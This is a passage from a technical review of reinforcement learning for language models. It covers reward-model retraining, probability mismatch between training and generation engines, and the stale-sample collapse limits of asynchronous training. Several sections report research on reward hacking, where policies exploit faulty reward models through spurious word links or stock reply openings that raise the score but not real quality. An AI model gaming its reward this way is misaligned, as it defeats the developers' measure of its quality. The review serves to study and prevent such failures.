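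Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Part of the advantage of keeping everything may come from having more data, since the first round had only 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found in 2022. But the newest 1,000 comparisons also beat the original 1,000, so it matters which policy wrote the answers. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, which would have separated the two effects.

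Combining reward models from different rounds was less useful. At 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or parameters gave little benefit over the latest model. At 160 million, averaging scores or using the lowest score came close to pooling all the data.

The starting policy mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous policy, the true reward fell again in the second round, and its average never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Such a policy carries its drift into the next round. It has also lost much of the variety in its answers, so a better scorer has little to reinforce, as with the collapsed policy in the judge run. Starting from a point between the previous policy's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting from the reference was the most reliable choice,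 but it discarded the policy's progress in every round.

Updating the reward model within a single run can also prevent collapse. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics against a fixed reward model collapsed near step 120. Its test accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was trained alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

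Retraining seems to require both old and new data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrained the reward model on early preference data labelled by the original reward model, mixed with comparisons between the updated policy and its predecessor. Using either kind of data alone gave a worse policy.

### When errors survived retraining

Correct labels are not enough to fix a reward model's error if the policy never writes the answers that would expose it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". When two answers had otherwise similar content, the labeller, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training comparisons, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in just 0.1% only the rejected answer did. The reward model learned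 to score answers with the word higher, and PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

They then ran five rounds of retraining, keeping all the data and restarting the policy each time. The word spread just as fast in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. The spread eventually slowed because the optimised policy used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in a new comparison usually contained it. Such comparisons diluted the false signal without contradicting it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Hahm and colleagues created the link between the word and quality deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

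In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model against the exploits a policy had found. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter model acting as a counsellor, and the original reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. With that reward model, the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39 over 200 steps. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

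Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, in which the rejected reply showed one of 20 known exploits and the preferred reply showed none. When they trained a new policy against the refitted reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, but the policy mostly used different exploits. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not show whether the model had become harder to exploit.

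However, nobody labelled these replies again. The preferred replies came from the top quarter of the old reward model's scores, and a judge model checked them for known exploits. Any scoring error not on the list of known exploits could therefore be treated as a good trait in the new data. Baldo and colleagues got better results by keeping the reward model unchanged and adding penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model checked 32 answers for new exploits and could add a penalty for one it found. The benchmark score ended at 3.84 with this method.

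### What would decide between the results

Gauthier and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both found that keeping all the old data helps, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues also continue from the latest policy in their standard runs, which failed for Wolf and colleagues.

| Experiment | Source of the new labels | Old data kept | Policy restarted | Result |
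|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | True reward | Last 10 rounds | No | Collapse |
| The same, with full memory | True reward | All | No | Close to the optimum |
| Wolf and colleagues, best setting | Gold model | All | Yes | Less overoptimization |
| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | All | Yes | Error persisted for several rounds |
| Baldo and colleagues | Old reward model and a list of exploits | All | Yes | New exploits |

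Retraining cannot correct a labeller's consistent errors. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defined the true reward, so every refit could bring the proxy closer to it. But if human labellers consistently overrate a confident tone, the reward model will learn that preference more precisely from new labels.

Even with a reliable labeller, old errors may persist or new ones may replace them. A developer can tell which by testing the refitted reward model on pairs that contain an old exploit and a good answer to the same prompt. If the model still scores the exploit higher, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to help much, and the remedy is a larger reward model or comparisons chosen to separate the exploit from real quality. If it scores the good answer higher but the true reward later falls for another reason, retraining has removed one error and the policy is now exploiting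 another. More retraining is then worthwhile only if the policy can drift further in each round before the true reward falls.

Wolf and colleagues saw such progress over four rounds, with the gains shrinking. The collapse in the small network developed over thousands of rounds. A decisive test would run many more rounds with the same policy and reward model, vary the labeller, the memory and the starting policy separately, and measure the true reward throughout.

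## When training and generation compute different probabilities

In the failures so far, the policy learned to exploit a faulty reward. A run can also collapse when an exact checker scores every answer correctly, because the surrogate objective may stop approximating the expected reward. Large training systems make this more likely by running two programs on the same parameters. A *generation engine*, built for speed, writes the answers, and a *training engine* computes the updates. The engines round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. So even a run that trains on every answer immediately learns from samples of a slightly different policy than the one it updates.

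### Deriving the surrogate objective

Let $\pi$ be the policy as the training engine computes it and $\mu$ the policy that wrote the answers. For token $t$, the importance ratio $\rho_t$ is now $\pi/\mu$. To get the expected reward of $\pi$ from answers written by $\mu$, each answer needs a weight equal to the product of its ratios:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big].$$

This is exact, but over thousands of tokens the product becomes too extreme to use. If every ratio is close to 1, the product is roughly $1 + \sum_t(\rho_t - 1)$, which gives the surrogate estimate of the gain:

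$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big] \approx J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The two gradients are

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\Big(\prod_s\rho_s\Big)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(y_t)\Big], \qquad \nabla L = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t\rho_t\nabla\ln\pi(y_t)\Big].$$

They agree at $\pi = \mu$, where every ratio is 1, and generally differ elsewhere.

For example, suppose an answer has two tokens, each A or B, and earns a reward of 1 if they differ. If $\mu$ picks A with probability 0.4 both times, its expected reward is 0.48. If the probability of A rises by $x$ at both positions, the surrogate gain is $0.4x$, but the true gain is $0.4x - 2x^2$. The true gain peaks at $x = 0.1$ and returns to zero at $x = 0.2$. At $x = 0.3$, the surrogate gain is 0.12, but the expected reward has fallen by 0.06. Either change alone would increase the expected reward, but the surrogate omits the $-2x^2$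 term that comes from making both at once.

### The classical error bound

An answer of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens that can interact like this, so the possible error grows with the square of the length. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-token distributions of $\pi$ and $\mu$ after any text. Changing the distribution of token $t$ alters the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. The distribution of the text before it has moved by at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$. The error at token $t$ is at most twice the product of these two numbers, and adding up the tokens gives

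$$|J(\pi)-J(\mu)-L(\pi)| \le 4\varepsilon^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1) = 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

In the two-token example, the bound is $4x^2$ and the actual error is $2x^2$, so the bound is fairly tight for very short answers.

Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this kind in 2002 for policies that mix an old policy with a new one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any two policies. Their setting discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $a$ as the largest advantage, and $L$ again standing for the estimated gain,

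$$J(\pi) \ge J(\mu) + L(\pi) - \frac{4a\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the answer length, and it is squared as well.

If $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, a standard inequality gives $\varepsilon^2 \le \delta/2$, so the bound for undiscounted answers becomes $T(T-1)\delta$. The table uses $\delta = 0.0001$ nats. Its last column gives a tighter bound from *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

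| Answer length in tokens | Classical bound on the error | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 | 35 |
| 32,768 | 107,000 | 740 |

For a ten-token answer, a surrogate gain of 0.02 guarantees a true improvement. The true gain cannot exceed 1, so the classical bound is uninformative beyond about 100 tokens. Keeping the bound below 0.1 at 4,096 tokens would require a KL divergence of less than six billionths of a nat at every token.

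The tighter bound grows as $T^{3/2}$ because KL divergence adds up along the text, so the total variation distance of the preceding text grows only as $\sqrt{t-1}$. Another bound from Li, Liu and colleagues uses the KL divergence $K$ of the whole answer and equals $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ when the divergences are small. With $K = 0.01$ and 4,096 tokens, it gives 8.2, and measuring total variation directly can lower this to 4.1. They call the result non-vacuous, but it is still several times the largest possible reward. Both $\delta$ and $K$ would have to be 82 times smaller to bring 8.2 down to 0.1.

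Many runs with long answers still improve, and the real error may be far below the bound. But the evidence that this works is empirical, since no theorem covers such runs. Schulman, Levine and colleagues had already found the theory too cautious to follow, because the penalty it recommends would make the steps very small. They instead limited the average KL divergence across states, since enforcing a limit at every state was impractical. They compared limits on the average and the maximum only on a simple pole-balancing task, where the average worked about as well.

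### Two sources of error and the effect of expert routing

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, use the first-order argument to explain which training methods stay stable. They split each ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

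The factor $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ compares the probabilities that the training and generation engines compute from the same parameters. The factor $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures staleness, or how much training has changed the policy since the answers were generated. The surrogate is reliable only if both factors stay close to 1.

*Mixture-of-experts* models make the difference between engines much larger. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, so the token goes through different parameters. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a system for large-scale training, points out that this can happen independently at every layer and for every token.

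In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by loading the same parameters into both engines. In a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model, the engines chose different experts in 3.7 layers per token on average and agreed in all 24 layers for only 8% of tokens. The log-probabilities of likely next tokens differed by more than 0.5 in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% in an ordinary model. Even where all 24 layers agreed, 4.5% of the differences exceeded 0.5, so routing at the current token can't be the whole explanation. Differences in how the engines routed earlier tokens may also contribute.

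### Which corrections prevented collapse

The Qwen team tested its explanation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The team trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Each update used 1,024 answers. The team deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the generation engine and 16-bit numbers in the training engine.

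The basic algorithm was REINFORCE with the group's mean reward subtracted, a weight of $\pi/\mu$ on each token (capped at 5), and PPO-style clipping. Some runs added *routing replay*, which makes the training engine reuse recorded expert choices. The recording can come from the generation engine or from the training engine's pass over the answers with the old parameters.

| Updates per batch | Method | Result |
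|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token weights | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| 1 | Token weights, divided by answer length | Stable, with lower accuracy |
| 1 | No token weights, with or without replay | Rapid collapse |
| 2 or 4 | Clipping or replay left out | Early collapse |
| 2 | Clipping and training-engine replay | Better than generation-engine replay |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping and generation-engine replay | Better than training-engine replay, which could not keep training stable under heavy reuse |

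In the runs with one update per batch, the parameters had not changed since the answers were generated, so staleness can't explain why the run without token weights collapsed. The policy's entropy also dropped sharply in that run. Unlike the most stable method, the original GRPO divides by answer length and doesn't correct for the difference between the training and generation engines.

With one update per batch, routing replay reduced the measured mismatch but did not improve accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replay has a drawback, because the training engine then optimises a policy that uses replayed expert choices instead of those its own router would make. Replay from the training engine avoids this problem in the first update on each batch, which may be why it does better than replay from the generation engine when each batch gets only two updates. With more updates, the greater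 stability of generation-engine replay seems to matter more.

*Relax* (2026), which describes another large training system, reports a similar pattern. Replay cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on a model of the same size, but rewards followed the same course with and without it. The runs were stable even without replay, so they do not show whether it would have prevented a collapse. *Miles v0.1* also warns that replay may help little when generation and training run at the same time, because other sources of mismatch remain. Replay also does not fix a router that sends most tokens to a few experts, a separate fault that *What Broke & Why* lists among the causes of degraded mixture-of-experts models.

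### How a small mismatch can push the policy the wrong way

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier analysis of why uncorrected updates do harm. Consider one position in an answer, and let $A$ be the expected advantage after each possible next token. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\nabla\ln\pi] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\ln\pi] + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,\nabla\ln\pi), \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\ln\pi] = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

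The covariance favors good tokens over bad ones, as training should. The product before it is zero when $\pi = \mu$. Otherwise, it pulls $\pi$ towards $\mu$ where the text so far is promising and pushes $\pi$ away from $\mu$ after a mistake, regardless of which token comes next. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove this effect, because the expected advantage is still positive or negative at individual positions.

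*Score centring* removes the product by subtracting the average of $\nabla\ln\pi$ under $\mu$ at each position, and exact importance weights also remove it. Li, Zhou and Lan compared the methods on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles. The table gives accuracy after 40 updates, with three runs per setting. Training with matched engines and fresh samples raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

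| Correction | 8-bit generation, current parameters | 16-bit generation, starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

A correction that fully repairs rounding errors can fail badly when the generation policy is out of date. The paper reports that the difference due to rounding stayed roughly constant, whereas the generation policy's lag grew with each update and made the next update less accurate. How staleness and the learning rate together determine the time to collapse is a separate question.

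However, forty updates of a small, ordinary model may be too few to show how rounding errors behave in a long run. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier reports in which the mismatch between engines rose sharply when training became unstable. That rise could be a cause or a result of the collapse.

### Why exact weights are unstable

Exact token weights remove the bias in the next-token distribution but add noise. Yu and colleagues trace the noise to a few tokens on which the engines disagree sharply. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the training and generation engines give to the sampled token, and let $s$ be the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Then

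$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{s}.$$

The same disagreement changes the ratio much more for a low-probability token. If $s = 1$, the ratio is 2.55 at $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 at $p = 0.99$.

They scored about 511,000 tokens with both engines, using one trained mixture-of-experts model. The average of $e^s$ was 7.07, and the average of its square was 9.2 million. These figures exaggerate the problem, because $e^s$ enters the weight only after multiplication by $1-p$. The averages of $(1-p)e^s$ and its square were 0.16 and 22.9. For $n$ independent tokens whose gradients have length at most $b$, the expected squared error of the update is at most

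$$\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^2\right].$$

The expectation is more than 20 with exact weights, compared with 1 if all weights were set to 1, so keeping noise within the same limit would take over 20 times as many tokens.

The figure of 9.2 million also depends on very few tokens. The largest value of $e^s$ is at least the average square divided by the average, or 1.3 million. A single token with a value that large supplies at least 36% of the sum of squares, so another sample of the same size could give a very different figure. The tokens also came from an earlier checkpoint, and may include some that the current generation policy would hardly ever produce.

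Developers therefore cap large weights or drop the tokens concerned. A fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens, where ordinary disagreements already produce large ratios. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of $1 + 2.3\,(1-p)$ instead, which is 3.07 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.02 at $p = 0.99$. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school arithmetic and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and three runs:

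| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Dropping tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap that depends on $p$ | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new cap did best on all three models, but it beat dropping tokens by at most 0.9 points, not much more than the variation between runs. The uncorrected runs still improved, unlike the Qwen team's. Answer length is a likely reason, since answers in the half-million-token sample averaged 128 tokens, while the Qwen team allowed up to 32,768. The Qwen team also used lower precision for generation.

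A badly chosen correction was much worse than none. Capping every correction weight at 1 left Qwen1.5-MoE with an average accuracy of 8.8%, far below its starting point. Also raising the smallest weights lowered accuracy to 6.0%. Small weights add almost nothing to the noise, so changing them only introduces bias.

### Rejecting whole answers

PPO's clip does not protect against these extreme ratios in answers with a negative advantage if the clipped ratio includes the difference between engines. For example, if the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. The clip leaves this token's gradient in place, so a rounding error multiplies the gradient by 900. (Li, Liu and colleagues describe this case with the two probabilities swapped, which would give a ratio near zero.)

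Dropping the token avoids that gradient, but the two policies remain just as far apart at that position, and the rest of the answer continues from a token to which the training policy may assign a very different probability. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore reject the whole answer if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They tested this on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. Token-level clipping increased the mismatch and lowered accuracy. Training was stable with a limit of either 0.05 nats on any single token or 0.001 nats on the answer's average. Looser limits of 0.1 nats per token and 0.002 nats on the average each failed alone but worked together.

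The theory does not explain this success. At a threshold of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens, even the tightest of the paper's worst-case bounds is around 2,600. The guarantee also requires the limit to hold for every text the policies could produce, in which case there would be nothing to reject. The paper acknowledges this and presents masking more modestly, as a way to remove the most damaging updates and show how often the limit fails. It also derives a guarantee without that requirement, but this one subtracts the share of rejected answers from the promised gain. At the suggested minimum acceptance rate of 70%, the loss is 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

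Rejection also discards a larger share of long answers than of short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, independently of the others, 90% of 1,000-token answers pass, but only 4% of 32,768-token answers do. Li, Liu and colleagues propose averaging scores over the answer to reduce this bias, though this weakens the guarantee.

### Improving the policy that users get

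Users receive answers from the generation engine, so a better training policy is useful only if the improvement carries over. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, write the change in the deployed policy's reward as

$$J(\mu')-J(\mu) = [J(\mu')-J(\pi')] + [J(\pi')-J(\pi)] + [J(\pi)-J(\mu)],$$

where a prime marks a policy after the update. Suppose both engines start at 60% accuracy and an update raises the training policy to 62%. If the same parameters lose three points in the generation engine, the deployed policy has fallen to 59%.

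The method loads each candidate update into the generation engine, estimates the gap $J(\mu')-J(\pi')$, and returns to the previous checkpoint if the estimate is too unfavourable. The method gave the best average accuracy on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 8-bit generation. The estimate is noisy, so the method needs some tolerance and can still accept a harmful update.

### Local drift that averages hide

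All the error bounds depend on a maximum divergence, which can be large even when the average is small. Suppose the two policies agree except in one kind of context, where the KL divergence is 1 nat. If that context comes up once in 10,000 tokens, it adds only 0.0001 nats to the average per token, but about a third of 4,096-token answers would contain it.

Models that use tools may be especially prone to this. After a search or a program run, the policy has to continue from text it did not write, which may differ from most of its earlier training data. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes large runs in which instability began in these contexts and built up before the average loss, reward, entropy or KL divergence changed.

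The post's evidence comes from a small reproduction with an open model. It tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio, separately for tokens before and after a tool call. The percentile grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in ordinary text, and restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Microsoft presents this as a qualitative result from short experiments. The result shows that a local measure can change while the averages do not, but not how often such growth ends in collapse or how long before collapse it appears. The post puts the reference policy in the denominator of the ratio. If that policy is a frozen starting model, the growth shows drift from the start of training, which does not necessarily make the importance weights noisier.

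Where a KL divergence is measured matters as much as how it is averaged. Li, Zhou and Lan report collapses that did not show up in a KL divergence computed on the generation policy's own texts. An outdated generation policy rarely writes the kinds of text that the current policy has moved towards, so a check on its answers can miss the places where the two differ most. They instead monitor the *effective sample size* of the weights $w$, which as a share of the batch is

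$$\frac{(\text{mean of } w)^2}{\text{mean of } w^2}.$$

This share equals 1 if all the importance weights are equal and approaches zero if a few dominate. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model that generated samples with outdated parameters, importance weighting began to fail at step 11, when the share fell below one half. Copying the current parameters to the generation engine at that point prevented the collapses. Copying removes the lag but not the rounding differences between the engines, so a run with 8-bit generation would still need to correct for rounding.

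## Training on stale samples: the stability limit and the time to collapse

Copying the current parameters to the generation engine takes time, and waiting for every answer before each update leaves processors idle while the longest answers finish. *Asynchronous* training avoids the wait by generating answers and updating the policy at the same time on separate processors. The generation engine then uses parameters that are several updates old. Song and colleagues measured how old these parameters can get before training collapses, and found that the limit depends on the learning rate.

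In their runs, the system synchronised the two engines every $S$ updates by copying the parameters across. The generating policy's lag grows from 0 to $S-1$ updates and then returns to 0. It averages $(S-1)/2$ updates, which is 3.5 for $S = 8$ and 15.5 for $S = 32$.

The algorithm was ordinary GRPO with a clip of 0.2 and a KL penalty weight of 0.001. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems. The optimiser was AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a constant learning rate $\eta$. An exact-match checker scored the final answers. A collapse lowered both the training reward and the accuracy on separate problems.

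### Two regularities in the sweeps

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with three values of $S$ and four learning rates. The table gives the update at which each run collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
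| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Every run with the product $S\eta$ up to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ stayed stable, and every run from $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ upwards collapsed. Longer runs of the 3B model at $S = 32$ narrowed the gap between these two values. With a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ ($S\eta = 2.56 \times 10^{-6}$), the model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

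Every run that collapsed did so when its cumulative learning rate, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, reached $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. A larger $S$ made collapse possible at lower learning rates but did not make it happen sooner.

For Qwen3-8B, trained on DAPO problems with $S = 16$, the budget was twice as large. Runs at the three higher learning rates collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320, and in each case the learning rate times the number of updates was $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The run at $10^{-7}$ was still stable after about 800 updates. Both the model and the training problems differed, so either could account for the larger budget. These runs used only one value of $S$, so they can't test whether the budget is independent of the lag.

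Suppose a developer trains one of the Llama models with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The product, $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$, is above the limit, so the run should fail. The budget runs out at update $3.2 \times 10^{-5} / 1.5 \times 10^{-7} \approx 213$. At that point the generation engine still has the parameters from update 192, so the failure appears in the training reward only after the seventh synchronisation, at update 224.

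A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $S = 32$, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, but the cumulative learning rate at the collapse was the same. Cutting the rate by a further 20% made the run stable. A reward that rises for 300 updates at $10^{-7}$ is thus no evidence that the settings are safe.

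The limit on $S\eta$ also means that a longer interval doesn't reduce the number of synchronisations needed to reach a given cumulative learning rate. At a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, reaching $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ takes 20 synchronisations whether $S$ is 8 or 32, but it takes four times as many updates when $S$ is 32.

### How stale samples could keep a policy moving one way

Song and colleagues explain the limit with a model in which the errors from stale samples reinforce the policy's recent movement. They define the bias as the difference between the expected gradient on stale samples and the expected gradient on fresh ones. With all sizes measured as root-mean-square values over the parameters, the bias after $k$ updates since the last synchronisation satisfies

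$$\|\text{bias}\| \le C\,U\,k\,\eta.$$

Here $U$ is the largest possible update before multiplication by the learning rate, so $Uk\eta$ is the furthest the policy can have moved since the last synchronisation. The constant $C$ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the generating policy falls behind. It has two parts because an outdated policy generates different answers and also changes the importance ratios. The bound grows between synchronisations and drops to zero at each one. It depends on the lag and the learning rate, unlike the general error bounds for the surrogate objective, but it requires the gradients to change smoothly near the current policy.

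The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction. A bias that opposes the policy's recent movement would slow it down, and one that reinforces that movement could keep it going. In GRPO, clipping opposes recent movement because it removes updates that would push a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. Group normalisation can oppose or reinforce the movement, because stale answers reflect an older success rate.

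Suppose a policy has improved from solving a problem 20% of the time to 30%, but still trains on groups of eight answers from the older policy. In a simplified version of GRPO with exact importance weights for whole answers, the paper's formula gives an update about 7% larger than fresh groups would. If the improvement is from 70% to 80%, the update is about 7% smaller. Stale normalisation therefore reinforces the policy's movement on hard problems and resists it on easy ones. This effect vanishes with groups of two or three answers. Song and colleagues did not measure whether the combined effect in their runs was to reinforce movement or resist it, so reinforcement remains an assumption.

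If the bias does reinforce movement, the next question is whether the movement sustains itself. Let $s_n$, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently the updates in interval $n$ push a group of parameters in one lasting direction. The model is

$$s_{n+1} = \Phi(\gamma s_n + \rho_n), \qquad \gamma = \frac{b\,u}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{S-1}{2}\,\eta.$$

The gain $\gamma$ measures the bias from stale samples relative to the gradient noise $\sigma$. The constant $b$ is the strength of the reinforcement, $u$ is the typical size of a normalised update, and $\rho_n$ is the ordinary learning signal, which fades over time. The function $\Phi$ levels off at 1 because AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so making an already consistent gradient larger hardly changes the step.

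One of the paper's examples is $\Phi(r) = r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With this function, a lasting drift exists only for $\gamma > 1$, and its consistency settles at $s = \sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^2}$.

| Gain $\gamma$ | Consistency $s$ | Cumulative learning rate needed, relative to full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | no lasting drift |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

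The threshold explains why $S\eta$ matters, since $(S-1)/2$ is roughly $S/2$. Far above the threshold, the drift speed is nearly constant, which explains why $S$ hardly affects the timing of the collapse. Just above it, the drift should be slow and the budget larger.

The Llama runs did not show this slowdown. The long stable run implies that the threshold for average lag times learning rate is at least $1.24 \times 10^{-6}$. This product was $1.55 \times 10^{-6}$ in the run with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, so that run's gain was at most 1.25 times the threshold. The run with $S = 8$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$ was much further above it. With this $\Phi$, the budget for the $S = 32$ run should be at least 1.56 times the budget for the $S = 8$ run, but the ratio was at most 1.33 according to the recorded times.

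The drift may therefore start abruptly at nearly full speed, or some other effect may have offset the slower drift. Song and colleagues constructed a different $\Phi$ with an abrupt start, but did not derive it from measurements. The model also needs an initial push large enough to start the lasting drift and a direction that survives each synchronisation.

### A validity region with a radius

To turn drift into a time of collapse, Song and colleagues model the validity region of the surrogate as a ball around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

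$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < R.$$

They assume that the first synchronised policy outside the ball is also the first to show the drop in reward. If the policy moves in a straight line and covers a distance $v$ per unit of cumulative learning rate, it leaves the ball when the cumulative learning rate reaches $R/v$, which would be about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the Llama models. The speed is $v = \sqrt{f}\,u\,s$, where $f$ is the share of parameters in the drifting group and $s$ is the level at which consistency settles.

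Real updates are noisy and the drift is not perfectly straight, so the exit theorem allows for errors. Suppose that the sum of the expected updates stays within $a + \varepsilon v\Lambda$ of a straight path of length $v\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the cumulative learning rate so far. The constant $a$ covers the early period before the drift settles, and $\varepsilon$ covers lasting errors in speed and direction. For a run of $T$ updates at a constant learning rate, let

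$$E = a + 2U\eta\sqrt{2T\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

The second term is an allowance for noise. If $E < R$ and the run is long enough that $(1-\varepsilon)vT\eta \ge R + E$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the exit happens within the run, at a cumulative learning rate between

$$\frac{R-E}{(1+\varepsilon)v} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{R+E}{(1-\varepsilon)v} + S\eta.$$

The proof splits the policy's displacement into expected drift and accumulated noise. A standard inequality for sums of random steps shows that the noise stays below its allowance throughout the run with probability $1-\delta$. The distance from $\theta_0$ is then between $(1-\varepsilon)v\Lambda - E$ and $(1+\varepsilon)v\Lambda + E$. The extra $S\eta$ is needed because the exit becomes visible only at the next synchronisation.

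Suppose that $E$ is 10% of $R$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the earlier run with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. By the theorem, the exit then occurs between updates 175 and 292, so the drop could appear at any synchronisation from the sixth to the ninth, instead of exactly at the seventh.

The actual guarantee is looser, because the noise allowance is large. Even in the most favourable case, where $a$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero and $U$ is no larger than $v$, a 95% guarantee for $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$ covers roughly updates 205 to 448. The observed collapse came at update 320. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$ the noise allowance exceeds $R$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore too weak to predict the close agreement between the Llama runs, which is an empirical finding. A tighter limit on the noise would strengthen the guarantee, but it would have to come from measurements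 of the updates.

### Why a run without persistent drift lasts longer

If successive updates point in unrelated directions, $n$ steps of size $\eta$ typically move the policy a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about $(R/\eta)^2$ steps to reach $R$. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to exit when the drift is persistent, but quadruples it when the movement is random.

The formal version assumes that the expected drift never exceeds some distance $a_0 < R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy then stays inside the ball for every

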